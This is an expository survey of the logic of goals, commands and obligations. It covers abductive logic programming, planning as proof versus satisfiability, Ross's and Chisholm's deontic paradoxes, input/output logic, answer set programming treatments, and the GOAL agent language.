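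The usual remedy is to assume that anything the database doesn't support is false. One way is to read each "if" as "if and only if", which logicians call completing the program. An event is then a threat only if it is a fire or a flood, and the only fire is e1. Once the agent has added the elimination, the goal follows from the completed program. Kowalski reports that Raymond Reiter showed in 1988 that the consistency, theoremhood and epistemic views agree in many cases under an assumption of this kind.

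Kowalski once preferred the theorem-proving view. Kowalski and Sadri (1996), in *Towards a unified agent architecture that combines rationality with reactivity*, required both queries and integrity constraints to be, roughly, theorems of the completed knowledge base. In their example, an agent has the goal of maintaining security, which its program defines as raising the alarm whenever there is an intruder. The agent replaces the goal with this definition, which gives it a rule for when to act. By 2010, Kowalski was convinced that truth in minimal models was the better account.

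Kowalski's change of mind had little effect on the agent's reasoning steps. The proof procedure in the 2010 book uses inference rules similar to those of an earlier one, and he says the two differ mainly in their semantics, that is, in what a successful derivation is taken to show. *Programming in Logic Without Logic Programming* (Kowalski and Sadri, 2016) mentions an older program, SATCHMO, that one can regard either as proving theorems or as generating models. Someone watching an agent reason step by step might not be able to tell which account its designer had in mind. The choice between the two accounts matters more for goals that are never finished.

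### Goals with no last instance

The goal about threats has no end date. There could be a fire at time 11, a flood at time 13 and further threats for as long as the agent exists, so D might have to contain infinitely many eliminations. According to Kowalski and Satoh, this would be hard to handle in an account that treats goals as theorems, but is easy in one based on generating models.

A proof starts from fixed premises and has finitely many steps. To prove that it eliminates every threat, the agent would need premises that cover all the threats and all its responses, including future ones. It does not have these premises at time 11. When the flood arrives at time 13, the premises change and the agent has to start again because, as Kowalski and Sadri put it, one cannot change the axioms "during the course of trying to prove a theorem".

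A sentence with infinitely many instances can still be provable. In his book, Kowalski uses mathematical induction to prove that X + 0 = X for every natural number X. The proof can be short because one pattern covers all the cases. Similarly, if the agent believed that an automatic sprinkler eliminates every threat within one unit of time, it could prove in a few lines that the sprinkler satisfies the goal. Proof is difficult when the agent has to choose each response separately and no general rule specifies in advance what it will do. In arithmetic, the gap between the two readings can be permanent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some "every" sentences unprovable, even though they are true in the minimal model.

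An agent that generates a model can deal with the threats one at a time. Kowalski and Sadri describe a programming language, KELPS, whose programs consist of if-then rules that the computer has to make true. The "if" part of each rule is about the past or present, and the "then" part is about the present or future. The computer stores only the current state of the world, the latest events and whatever it still has to watch for or do. But because every fact and event has a time, the whole history still forms a single model, which may be infinite. Kowalski and Sadri prove that if the computer eventually achieves every goal it takes on, all the rules are true in that model, so the computer never has to inspect the whole model.

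Such a goal is easy to pursue, but success is not certain. The agent may handle a hundred threats in time and then meet one that it cannot eliminate, and it can never report that it has achieved the goal for good. The agent with the sprinkler has a guarantee, but only if its belief about the sprinkler is true.

Truth in a model also leaves the agent a lot of freedom. In another of Kowalski and Sadri's examples, the rule is "if you see a wolf, cry wolf one moment later", and a wolf appears at time 3. The rule is true if the agent cries wolf at time 4, even if it also cries wolf at times 1 and 2 or has a drink. In a variant, the rule applies only outdoors, and the agent can make it true without ever crying wolf, by going inside at time 1.

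KELPS can produce only the first kind of behaviour, in which every action responds to a rule whose conditions have already come true. Kowalski and Sadri prove that it can generate all the models of this kind and no others. A KELPS agent would therefore never go indoors before the wolf came, even though doing so would satisfy the rule. They call the system incomplete for this reason. Conventional systems of condition-action rules would also be incomplete if we read their rules as goals to make true.

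### Planning by proof and planning by satisfiability

Both readings also appear in research on planning, where a computer looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) extends a method of automated proof called resolution so that it can construct solutions to problems. Green's program, QA3, solved the "Monkey and Bananas" puzzle, in which a monkey has to push a box under hanging bananas and climb onto it to reach them.

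In this approach, the premises describe the starting situation and what each action does, and the program tries to prove that there is a situation in which the monkey has the bananas. The name of a situation lists the actions that lead to it, for example "the situation that results from pushing the box, climbing it and grasping the bananas", so the name can serve as the plan. A proof that such a situation exists may not identify it. Green's thesis of the same year, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, therefore gave a procedure that can also find an object meeting the stated condition, where a simpler system would only answer yes or no.

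The program proves that pushing, climbing and grasping would get the monkey the bananas. This conclusion is something to believe, and it is true whether or not the monkey moves. Proving it therefore does not achieve the goal, and the monkey still has to carry out the plan.

In *Planning as satisfiability* (1992), Kautz and Selman included the goal among the sentences that have to be true and looked for a model in which all of them are true. Rintanen's *Planning and Satisfiability* describes the encoding, which has a separate true-or-false variable for each feature of the world at each point in time. Some clauses describe how the world can change from one time to the next, and others state the initial situation and the goal. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause, and the plan consists of the actions assigned true.

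This method needs a fuller description of the world than proof does. Suppose a robot has to get from room A to room B in one step, and the planner has only these sentences:

- The robot is in A at time 0.
- The robot is in B at time 1.
- If the robot moves at time 0, then it is in A at time 0 and in B at time 1.

The second sentence is the goal. All three sentences are true in a model where the robot turns up in B without moving. Kautz and Selman discuss such anomalous models, including ones where the world changes without any action and ones where an action occurs even though its preconditions are false. The planner can exclude the robot's unexplained arrival by adding that a robot in A that does not move is still in A at the next moment, and that it is never in both rooms at once. The robot then moves in every remaining model.

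Anomalous models cause fewer problems for a planner that looks for proofs. A proof has to hold in all models of the premises, so an extra model may prevent the planner from proving that a good plan works, but it cannot lead it to prove that a bad plan works. A planner that needs only one model can produce a useless plan from a single anomalous one. ALP avoids this problem by using the minimal model, where a basic sentence is false unless the agent derives it or adds it. In that model, the fire at time 11 cannot go out by itself. But the agent may add any sentence in A, so the protection depends on which sentences A contains.

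Neither reading has consistently worked better in practice. According to *Planning via Natural Deduction*, mainstream AI gradually abandoned Green's method because it seemed intractable, but newer work using a different style of automated proof has made it surprisingly efficient. Kautz, in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that the 1992 idea began as a way to generate interesting test problems for solvers and did not look practical. In 1996 his and Selman's planner, Satplan, became competitive with other planners. Within a few years heuristic search planners seemed far better, but Satplan then unexpectedly won a planning competition. These reversals probably reflect the speed of particular programs more than which reading of a goal is right.

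### Observations treated as goals

In ALP, a "goal" can be something that nobody wants. Kowalski and Satoh give a small program with two rules. There is smoke one moment after a fire, and there is smoke one moment after a prank. The agent observes smoke at time 12. The observation goes into G, and the candidate assumptions in A are fires and pranks. Either D = {fire at time 11} or D = {prank at time 11} makes the observation true in the minimal model.

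Explaining the smoke is formally the same task as dealing with the threat. In both cases the agent looks for a D that makes G true in the minimal model of P ∪ D. But the agent has to act to eliminate the threat, while it only supposes the fire that explains the smoke. If it confused the two, it might play a prank to account for the smoke, or suppose that it had eliminated the threat and leave the fire burning. Kowalski acknowledges that treating observations as goals extends the notion of a goal, but defends this because planning and explaining are both special cases of finding assumptions from which to derive a conclusion.

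The observation is a belief by the test of direction of fit. If the smoke was actually steam, the agent should give up the sentence "there is smoke at time 12", and it has no reason to produce any smoke. The sentence has to be true only in the agent's model. Kowalski and Satoh's framework cannot represent this difference because, as they say, their simplified approach does not distinguish the world from beliefs about the world. They also allow G to contain physical constraints, such as that a library book cannot be out on loan and available at the same time. This is true of the book without anyone's effort, but a librarian may have to work to keep it true of the catalogue.

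The agent could avoid the problem by storing the smoke in P as a plain fact, but it would then not notice the threat, because the rules run from causes to effects and nothing would follow about a fire. The passenger on the underground could infer a fire directly from smoke because she had a rule that runs the other way, "there is a fire if there is smoke". Kowalski notes that such rules make the reasoning simpler and build in a preference for one explanation, while rules from cause to effect are closer to how things happen.

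Mixing the two kinds of goal can lead an agent to choose what to believe according to how little it would then have to do. Suppose the rules about smoke and the rules about threats are in the same program, and G contains both the observation of smoke at time 12 and the goal of eliminating every threat. One solution is to assume a fire at time 11 and eliminate it at time 13. Another is to assume a prank, which satisfies both sentences in G without any action because a prank is not a threat. An agent that preferred the smallest D would choose the prank, and so would one that preferred models with fewer dangers in them.

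To prevent this, the agent has to judge explanations by the evidence and actions by their results. In Kowalski's example, either rain or a sprinkler could have made the grass wet. Drops of water on the skylight favour rain, because rain explains both observations. Kowalski and Satoh leave open how an agent should rank its models, so their framework allows such a standard but does not supply one.

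The designer could also sort the sentences in A. KELPS, for instance, separates the agent's own actions from external events. This helps with the fire and the prank if somebody else would have had to cause them, but an agent's own past actions can also explain things. A gardener who finds the grass wet may suppose that she left the sprinkler on last night, which is not an instruction to turn it on. The designer could come closer by also sorting by time, so that only the agent's own future actions count as things to do. But people also predict their own future actions. Someone on a diet may expect to give in and eat the cake, and "I eat the cake tonight" is then something she only supposes, even though it is about her own future action.

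## Commands and obligations: reasoning with sentences that are not true or false

The agent in the fire example stores its goal as an ordinary sentence, which is false until the agent eliminates the threat. A fire chief would more naturally say "Put out the fire!", and nobody could sensibly reply "That's false." Such commands are a problem for logic, because textbooks call an inference valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are all true. In *Directives and Norms*, Ross (1968) reports the long-standing opinion that logic can deal only with statements, because only statements can be true or false.

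### Jørgensen's dilemma

Still, people seem to draw conclusions from commands. In *Imperatives, Logic of*, Vranas (2010) imagines a restaurant sign telling people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. You tell a well-dressed stranger at the door not to go in if she has no reservation. When she asks why, you answer that it follows from the sign, and you seem to be right.

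The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the puzzle in 1937. He accepted that commands are neither true nor false, but found that conclusions from commands can be "just as inescapable" as those of any ordinary argument. So either these are not inferences, or some inferences do not depend on truth.

One way to apply logic to commands is to say that they have truth values. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, discusses the proposal that "Shut the door!" means "I command you to shut the door", which is true whenever the speaker means it. But then every seriously meant command is true, so one such command could never be false while another is true. "Shut the door!" would therefore follow from "Post the letter!" or any other command. Georges Kalinowski pointed out that people call it true that slander is prohibited. Hansen replies that this confuses truth with a society's recognition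 of a norm, and that Kalinowski did not extend the claim to commands in the strict sense.

### Obeying a command and its being in force

Most logicians have looked for something other than truth that premises could pass on to a conclusion. Walter Dubislav suggested what he called a trick. To reason from the command "Thou shalt not kill", we first describe the world in which everyone obeys it, where no human being kills another. Since Cain and Abel are human beings, it follows that Cain does not kill Abel. We then turn this conclusion back into a command, "Cain shall not kill Abel." Jørgensen adopted the proposal, and Nicholas Rescher later gave a nearly equivalent definition: an inference between commands is valid if there is no possible situation in which people satisfy all the premises but not the conclusion.

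This is a logic of satisfaction. It explains the restaurant case, since nobody can obey the sign and still walk in without a reservation. It also explains an example that Hansen builds from a suggestion by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. If a door cannot open until someone unlocks it, whoever carries out an order to open it also unlocks it. But the same logic lets us infer "Rob somebody!" from "Support your aged parents!" if robbery is the only way to get the money.

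The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a simpler difficulty in 1941. The logic of satisfaction lets us infer "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!", because anyone who posts the letter does one of the two. But a person who asks you to post a letter has not offered you the choice of burning it, so burning it would not carry out any instruction you were given.

Ross therefore distinguished a command's satisfaction from its validity, meaning whether it is in force, as a law can be. In a logic of validity, an inference is correct only if the conclusion is in force whenever the premises are. Posting the letter satisfies both commands, but only the original seems to be in force.

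A logic of validity needs an account of what puts a command in force, which is difficult to give. If a command is in force only when someone has issued it, almost nothing follows from any command. For example, whoever said "Thou shalt not kill" did not separately command Cain not to kill. Vranas considers a less strict standard, on which a command is binding if there is an undefeated reason to do what it prescribes. But he notes that without a formal account of such reasons, it is unclear how to check whether an inference is valid.

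A defender of the logic of satisfaction can reply that Ross's inference does no harm, because the original command still applies and burning the letter violates it. Kowalski and Satoh take this view. In their framework, if the goals are to mail the letter and not to both mail and burn it, the minimal model contains only the mailing. "The letter is mailed or burned" is true in that model, but the agent cannot achieve its goals by burning the letter. They conclude that the paradox comes from confusing satisfying an obligation with deriving one obligation from others.

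This works as long as the agent remembers the premise. But inferences are useful partly because we can use the conclusion by itself. Someone who correctly believes that the letter is in the post can tell a colleague that it is either in the post or in the fire, and the colleague learns something true, though less informative. If someone who was told to post the letter passes on only the instruction "post it or burn it", the colleague may burn it.

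### From a goal to a way of achieving it

In 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed that practical reasoning should preserve satisfactoriness, rather than satisfaction or validity. A plan is satisfactory, relative to a set of goals, if carrying it out guarantees that the agent achieves all of them. In his example, a man has to be in London at 4.15 and knows that the 2.30 train will get him there, so he decides to catch the 2.30. This is a reasonable way to choose what to do, because catching the train is enough to achieve the goal. The same reasoning would be a fallacy in an argument about what is true, since he could be in London at 4.15 without having caught that train.

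Satisfactoriness reverses the direction of the logic of satisfaction. If a plan is satisfactory, then so is any more specific plan that includes it.

| Inference | Preserves satisfaction | Preserves satisfactoriness | New command seems to be in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Post it" to "Post it or burn it" | Yes | No | No |
| From "Post it or burn it" to "Post it" | No | Yes | No |
| From "Post it" to "Post it and smash a window" | No | Yes | No |

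Kenny's logic blocks Ross's inference but allows the one about the window. Kenny can reply that the person presumably also has the goal of keeping the windows intact, and once that goal is included, no satisfactory plan involves smashing a window. A plan can therefore stop being satisfactory when the agent acquires another goal. For example, the 2.30 train becomes a bad choice for a man who also has to meet someone at three.

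The two logics seem to cover different steps in planning. The logic of satisfaction identifies what is necessary for a goal, such as unlocking the door in order to open it. Kenny's logic identifies what is sufficient, such as catching the 2.30, as does abductive logic programming when it searches for actions that make a goal true. Neither logic determines which commands are in force. For example, the man on his way to London is not commanded to take the 2.30 if the 2.00 would also get him there in time.

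### Conditional commands and reasons

Conditional commands cause further trouble for the logic of satisfaction. Vranas holds that a person satisfies "If it rains, run" by running in the rain and violates it by standing still in the rain. On a dry day, in his view, she does neither, and the command is avoided. Some philosophers would say instead that she satisfies it then, much as the hungry fox could make her rule true by never becoming hungry.

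Vranas gives the example of a university that tells candidates to apply if they score at least 600 on an admissions test. It seems to follow that they should apply if they score at least 700. But a candidate who scores 650 and applies satisfies the first instruction and avoids the second, because its condition is not met, so the inference does not preserve satisfaction. Conversely, anyone who satisfies the first instruction also satisfies "If you score at least 500, apply", which clearly does not follow from it.

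A logician could count an inference as valid whenever nobody can violate the conclusion without violating a premise. This gives the right answer for both test scores. But it also lets us infer "If you don't apply, burn down the admissions office" from "Apply", because a candidate who applies cannot violate the conditional command. Vranas makes the same point with a different example.

In his own account, Vranas distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way in which a reason can support a command. An inference is weakly valid if every reason that weakly supports the premise also weakly supports the conclusion, and the definition of strong validity is parallel. Ross's inference is weakly but not strongly valid, which Vranas thinks largely explains why people's intuitions about it conflict. But the inference from "Apply" to the grim conditional command is also weakly valid, so anyone who defends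 Ross's inference on this ground has to accept that one too.

### Fine's diagnosis

The philosopher Kit Fine starts from the acts that comply with a command rather than the situations that result from them. As Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, explains the account, command A entails command B if two conditions hold:

1. Every act that complies with A contains an act that complies with B.
2. Every act that complies with B is part of some act that complies with A.

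On this account, "Go to the bank and go to the supermarket" entails "Go to the bank". Whoever makes both trips makes the trip to the bank, and every trip to the bank is part of some pair of trips that complies with the longer command. Ross's inference fails because it meets condition 1 but not condition 2. Its conclusion, "Post it or burn it", introduces a new way of complying, since burning the letter is not part of any act of posting it. Fine extends the account to conditional commands in *Compliance and Command III*.

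Fine requires compliance to be exact, meaning that no part of the act may be irrelevant to the command. Elgin objects with a case in which Jill tells Jack to fill one beaker with red liquid and one with blue. Jack presses a button that fills one beaker with red and the other halfway with blue, then tops up the blue from a jug. He has surely done what he was told. But Fine's account requires him to have performed one act that exactly complies with "Fill one beaker with red" and another that exactly complies with "Fill one beaker with blue". Pressing the button does too much for the first command and too little for the second, and pouring from the jug doesn't fill an empty beaker.

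The treatment of Ross's paradox depends on exactness, so the objection affects it too. If opening the window and burning down the building together counted as complying with "Open the window", then burning down the building would be part of a complying act, and condition 2 would hold for the inference from "Open the window" to "Open the window or burn down the building". Fine therefore cannot deal with Jack's button simply by dropping exactness. He would need a looser notion of compliance that still excludes burning down the building.

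### Statements about what is obligatory

Hansen concludes that there is no logic of commands. When we seem to infer one command from another, he argues, we are describing what people have to do according to commands already given, and descriptions can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* illustrates the difference between issuing a rule and describing one with the sentence "You may park here for one hour." A traffic officer can use it to grant permission, while a passer-by can use it to report the local rules, and his report is false if he has misread them.

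Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It became an established field after Georg Henrik von Wright published a system in 1951. The usual benchmark is standard deontic logic, which adds an operator O, for "it is obligatory that", to ordinary propositional logic. Besides the usual logical truths and the rule that q follows from p and p → q, it has two axioms and a rule:

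- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p
- NEC: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

Under K, if a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, so is its "then" part. D rules out conflicting obligations. NEC makes logical truths obligatory, which sounds odd, but logicians generally accept it as a technical convenience. The system has no axiom Op → p, because people can violate their obligations. In the standard semantics, Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world, that is, every world where nobody violates the obligations that hold in the actual world.

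NEC and K together give a further rule, RM. If p → q is a theorem, then O(p → q) is a theorem by NEC, and Op → Oq follows by K. So whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Since "the letter is posted" implies "the letter is posted or burned", RM brings back Ross's paradox, this time for statements about obligations. Treating commands as descriptions therefore answers Jørgensen's dilemma but does not explain what is wrong with Ross's inference.

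### Gentle murder and Jones's neighbours

The problem is worse with duties that apply only when someone has broken another duty, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives an everyday example. You ought to keep a promise, but if you break it, you ought to apologise.

James Forrester published the most troublesome example in 1984. It is obligatory that Doe does not kill his mother. If he does kill her, it is obligatory that he kills her gently. Doe does kill her. With k for "Doe kills his mother" and g for "Doe kills her gently", the premises are O¬k, k → Og, and k. The contradiction then takes four steps:

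1. From k and k → Og, we get Og.
2. Killing gently is killing, so we may treat g → k as a logical truth.
3. By RM, Og → Ok, and therefore Ok.
4. By D, Ok → ¬O¬k, which contradicts the premise O¬k.

Even without step 4, Doe would have an obligation to kill his mother because he is going to kill her.

Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963 does not need RM to produce a contradiction. It consists of four sentences:

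1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But each obvious way to write them in standard deontic logic loses one of these properties. In each version, sentence 1 is O go and sentence 4 is ¬go.

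| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O¬tell | The four sentences are contradictory |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| go → O tell | ¬go → O¬tell | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

In the top row, sentences 1 and 2 imply O tell by K, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O¬tell, and D does not allow both. In the middle row, sentence 3 adds nothing because it follows from sentence 1. "Jones goes" implies "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them", because the "if" part is then false, so RM makes this conditional obligatory. RM also makes "if Jones does not go, he tells them" obligatory for the same reason, so the formula gives Jones no guidance about whether to tell them if he does not go. In the bottom row, sentence 2 is true just because Jones does not go.

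The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nearly universal agreement that no combination of an ordinary "if" and a one-place "ought" can express sentence 3. Many logicians have therefore adopted a two-place operator, O(q/p), for "q is obligatory given p". Others have argued that the duty to go lapses once it is too late for Jones to go. But Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, recall a version of the puzzle in which nothing changes over time. In it, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. The duty not to have a dog still holds, and so does the duty to put up a sign.

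### Input/output logic

David Makinson wrote in 1999 that "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or as false". In 2000 he and Leendert van der Torre presented input/output logic, which is based on this view. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), which produces the obligation x when a is the case. In the simplest version, the input is the facts and everything that follows from them. The output is the x of every pair whose a is in the input, together with whatever follows from these obligations.

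Norms have no truth value, but the claim that a given code of norms produces a given obligation under given facts is either true or false. Input/output logic therefore lets us answer Jørgensen's dilemma by reasoning about what norms produce without treating the norms as premises.

Chisholm's example has three norms: (always, go), (go, tell) and (¬go, ¬tell). If the input contains ¬go, the simplest version produces the obligations to go and not to tell. Some versions reuse obligations as inputs, so the obligation to go produces an obligation to tell, and the contradiction returns. Makinson and van der Torre later added a consistency test, which uses only the largest sets of norms whose output is compatible with the facts. Since Jones does not go, the test sets aside (always, go), and the only remaining obligation is not to tell.

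*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses a similar test, requiring the obligations it derives to be consistent with the facts. The general obligation not to kill then holds as long as the facts include no killing. If they do include one, the system derives only the obligation to kill gently.

The simplest version of input/output logic does not solve Ross's paradox, because its last step adds everything that follows from the obligations it has collected. An obligation to post the letter still yields an obligation to post it or burn it. In the gentle murder case, "kill gently" still yields "kill". The consistency test prevents a contradiction only by leaving the norm against killing out of the calculation. To find out whether Doe has done wrong, a judge has to rerun the calculation without the test and compare the result with the facts.

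### Obligation as the best way to satisfy a goal

Kowalski and Satoh keep ordinary logic and change the sentence that expresses the obligation. If nobody can violate an obligation p, then the goal is p. If people can violate it, the goal is p ∨ s, where ∨ means "or" and s is a worse alternative. "Do not keep a book after the return date" becomes "If you have a book, then it is not overdue or you are liable to a fine." A separate ordering ranks models in which p is true above those in which s is true.

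The idea goes back to Herbert Bohnert, who suggested in 1945 that the command "do a" is short for "either you will do a or else s". Alan Ross Anderson similarly defined Op as "necessarily, if not p, then s", with the same sanction s for every obligation. Kowalski and Satoh drop "necessarily" and give each obligation its own alternative. They also add the ranking to the beliefs, goals and candidate assumptions of abductive logic programming. The agent must then find assumptions that make all the goals true in a model that no other such model outranks. An obligation Op follows from the framework if p is true in all the best models.

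In their treatment of gentle murder, the beliefs are that a gentle killing is a killing and that a violent killing is a killing. The goals are:

- Doe does not kill, or there is a penalty.
- If Doe kills, then he kills gently or there is a severe penalty.
- Doe does not kill both gently and violently.

The candidate assumptions are the two ways of killing and the two penalties. The ranking prefers models without penalties. If we leave out models with needless penalties, three remain:

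| What Doe does | Sentences true in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Does not kill | None of them | Best |
| Kills gently | kill, kill gently, penalty | Worse |
| Kills violently | kill, kill violently, penalty, severe penalty | Worst |

"Doe does not kill" is true in the only best model, so Doe has an obligation not to kill. Adding "Doe kills" to the beliefs as a fact eliminates the top row and makes the gentle killing the best model, so the framework implies that Doe ought to kill gently. The two obligations don't contradict each other because they come from different sets of facts. If the fact is instead that Doe kills violently, only the bottom row remains, with both penalties.

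Kowalski and Satoh also give a version without penalties, which ranks models without a killing above those with one. This version gives the same results for the first two rows, but a violent killing makes its goals impossible to satisfy. So an obligation needs an explicit worse alternative if the agent is to keep reasoning after someone violates it.

By Kowalski and Satoh's definition, "Doe ought to kill" also follows once the killing is a fact, since the killing is then true in every best model. They accept the same kind of result in the Good Samaritan paradox, where Jones has a duty to help Smith after a robbery and the framework implies that the robbery was obligatory. They admit this is unintuitive, but point out that nobody has to bring about something that is already a fact. This is convincing for a robbery that has already happened. But in Doe's case, the killing counts as a fact while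 his method is still open, so presumably he hasn't killed yet. If he could still stop, an agent that records the killing as a fact will look for a gentle method and ignore the better option of not killing.

### What the ranking costs and gains

In a modal logic, meaning one with operators such as O, the operators can appear inside larger sentences, as in "If Ann is obliged to pay, then Ben is permitted to leave." This framework cannot express such sentences because it treats every goal as a whole as something to make true, so no goal can have an obligation as one of its parts. All conditional obligations in effect have the form O(p → q). Kowalski and Satoh reply that practical systems manage under the same restriction. SBVR, a standard for business rules, tags most rules with a single operator for the whole sentence. For example, "if an invoice was issued on a certain date, it is obligatory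 that it is paid within 30 days" becomes "it is obligatory that each invoice is paid within 30 days of being issued."

The restriction also helps with Chisholm's example, because it leaves only one way to write the conditionals. The goals are "if Jones goes, he tells them" and "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them", and the ranking prefers models in which he goes. The best model is the one in which he goes and tells them. To represent his not going, Kowalski and Satoh remove his going from the candidate assumptions, and in the remaining model he stays at home and tells nobody. As in standard deontic logic, the duty to go makes the conditional about not going obligatory, since Jones goes in the only best model, which makes the conditional true there. But the conditional is also a goal in its own right, so it still applies when he does not go, and it rules out the model in which he stays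 at home and tells them he is coming.

The framework also allows conflicting obligations, which axiom D of standard deontic logic excludes as contradictory. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man in occupied France ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his aged mother, but he cannot do both. Kowalski and Satoh attach a separate sanction to failing to meet each obligation. The two best models each contain one sanction, and the framework implies only that he ought to join or stay.

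Keeping the ranking outside the logic makes it easier to accept an imperfect solution. Someone who must colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ, preferably with as few colours as possible, can look for any correct colouring first and improve it if there is time. If "fewest colours" were part of the goal, a correct colouring with one colour too many would be a failure.

But the goals alone then don't show what the obligation is. Either outcome satisfies the goal "Return the book on time or be liable to a fine", so a borrower who keeps the book and pays the fine has achieved it. Only the ranking of the two outcomes distinguishes the fine from a rental fee. If the designer omits the ranking or gets it wrong, the agent may violate every obligation it has while satisfying all its goals. The agent also can't use the logic to derive or dispute the ranking, because no sentence in its goals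 or beliefs states it.

### The paradoxes in answer set programming

Gupta and colleagues try to avoid a separate ranking. They use answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several models. An obligation p becomes a constraint that eliminates every model in which p does not hold. The constraint cannot make p true in a model, so it does not turn "Jones ought to go" into "Jones goes". If the obligation may fail under some condition, the programmer adds that condition, and the constraint does not apply when it holds.

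For Chisholm's example, the program eliminates models in which Jones does not go, unless it contains some other ground for "Jones does not go". Two more constraints require him to tell the neighbours if he goes and not to tell them if he doesn't. If the programmer adds the fact that he does not go, the constraint about going no longer applies, and the only remaining model is the one in which he does not tell them. The gentle murder program works in the same way, and every killing in its models is gentle. A violent killing therefore leaves it with no model, as in Kowalski and Satoh's version without penalties.

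Gupta and colleagues consider this approach simpler than ranking models and choosing the best, and it probably is for checking what has already happened. It is less suitable for deciding what to do. If the program may assume either that Jones goes or that he does not, it has one model in which he goes and tells the neighbours and another in which he does neither. The program does not favour the model in which he does his duty, because assuming he stays at home is enough to disable the constraint. Kowalski and Satoh's ranking would select the model in which he goes.

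The translation also replaces "is required to" with "does" when an obligation appears in the "if" part of a rule. In one example, workers must wear protective suits in a hazardous area, and anyone required to wear a suit must evacuate when the alarm sounds. The program applies the evacuation rule to workers who are wearing suits. If the program has dropped the obligation to wear a suit, the evacuation rule no longer applies to a worker without one.

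An earlier ASP treatment, *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023), keeps a ranking inside the program. It uses weak constraints, which a model may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a level of importance, and the preferred models are those with the lowest penalties, compared first at the most important level. In one example, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. Both duties are constraints, but helping the child is at a higher level, so in the preferred model she breaks the promise.

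Hatschka and colleagues also warn against treating a violation as an exception. In their example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea are an exception and may have fences. A seaside owner with a fence has done nothing wrong, whereas an inland owner with a white fence has followed the second rule but still broken the first. Gupta and colleagues handle exceptions and violations the same way. Their program drops the rule against eating with one's fingers when someone serves asparagus, which is an exception, and drops Jones's duty when he fails to go, which is a violation. In their example of a borrowed car, the program records that the borrower failed to return it by noon, but it derives this from a listed cause such as illness. If the borrower is late for no listed reason, the program has no model.

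## Which combinations of beliefs and goals are rational at one time

A mother whose child needs to go to hospital on the evening she promised to go out to dinner can rationally want to be in both places. But if she believed that she would spend the whole evening at the restaurant and also that she would spend it at the hospital, at least one belief would be false and she would have to give one up. The main logics of agency differ on whether the goals an agent has adopted may conflict as desires can, and on what its beliefs imply about its goals.

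### The axioms of the GOAL language

In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues present GOAL, a programming language in which an agent has a store of beliefs and a store of goals, both written in the same logical language. The beliefs must be consistent as a whole, but each goal need only be consistent on its own and not already implied by the agent's beliefs. Anything that follows logically from a single goal is also a goal if it meets these two conditions.

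With B for "believes that" and G for "has the goal that", the axioms are:

- B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq)
- ¬B(false)
- ¬G(false)
- Bp → ¬Gp
- If p → q is a logical truth, then ¬Bq → (Gp → Gq).

A further rule makes the agent believe every logical truth. Together with the first axiom, this rule lets the agent combine its beliefs. Suppose it believes p and believes q. It also believes p → (q → (p ∧ q)), which is a logical truth, so applying the first axiom twice gives the belief that p ∧ q. G has no axiom like the first, so an agent with the goals p and q need not have the goal p ∧ q. It can even have both p and ¬p as goals, because the third axiom rules out only individual goals that contradict themselves.

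De Boer and colleagues describe an agent with two goals, being at home and being at the movies. Nobody can be in both places at once, but the agent could see a film and then go home. If the language could mention times, the goals would be "at some time I am at home" and "at some time I am at the movies", which are consistent and could be combined without harm. These goals seem to conflict only because the language leaves out times. But the axioms would also allow an agent to have two goals for the same moment that really conflict.

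The fourth axiom means that an agent cannot have as a goal anything it already believes to be true. Once it believes that it is at home, being at home is no longer one of its goals. The agent also cannot have a logical truth as a goal, since it believes every logical truth. The last axiom has the same restriction. If a shopper's goal is to have butter and bread in the basket, then having bread in the basket is normally also a goal, unless she believes the bread is already there.

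This restriction suits achievement goals, the kind de Boer and colleagues have in mind. It does not suit a maintenance goal such as eliminating every threat in time. An agent may believe it will meet that goal, for instance because it trusts an automatic sprinkler, but still need to keep the goal in case the sprinkler fails. According to *Reasoning about want*, some linguists propose a stricter condition for the verb "want", on which "Ann wants p" presupposes that Ann believes that p is possible and that p is false. A GOAL agent only has to lack the belief that p is true.

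The last axiom also allows Ross's inference from the goal of posting the letter to the goal of posting or burning it, unless the agent already believes that the letter is posted or burned. As with commands, this inference is harmless as long as the agent keeps the original goal.

### Worlds believed possible and worlds chosen

Another way to represent goals is with possible worlds, as in Cohen and Levesque's influential theory (*Intention is Choice with Commitment*, 1990). Each world is a complete course of events, past and future. One set contains the worlds the agent believes possible, and another contains the worlds it has chosen, meaning those that fit its goals. The agent believes p if p is true in every world in the first set, and has the goal p if p is true in every world in the second.

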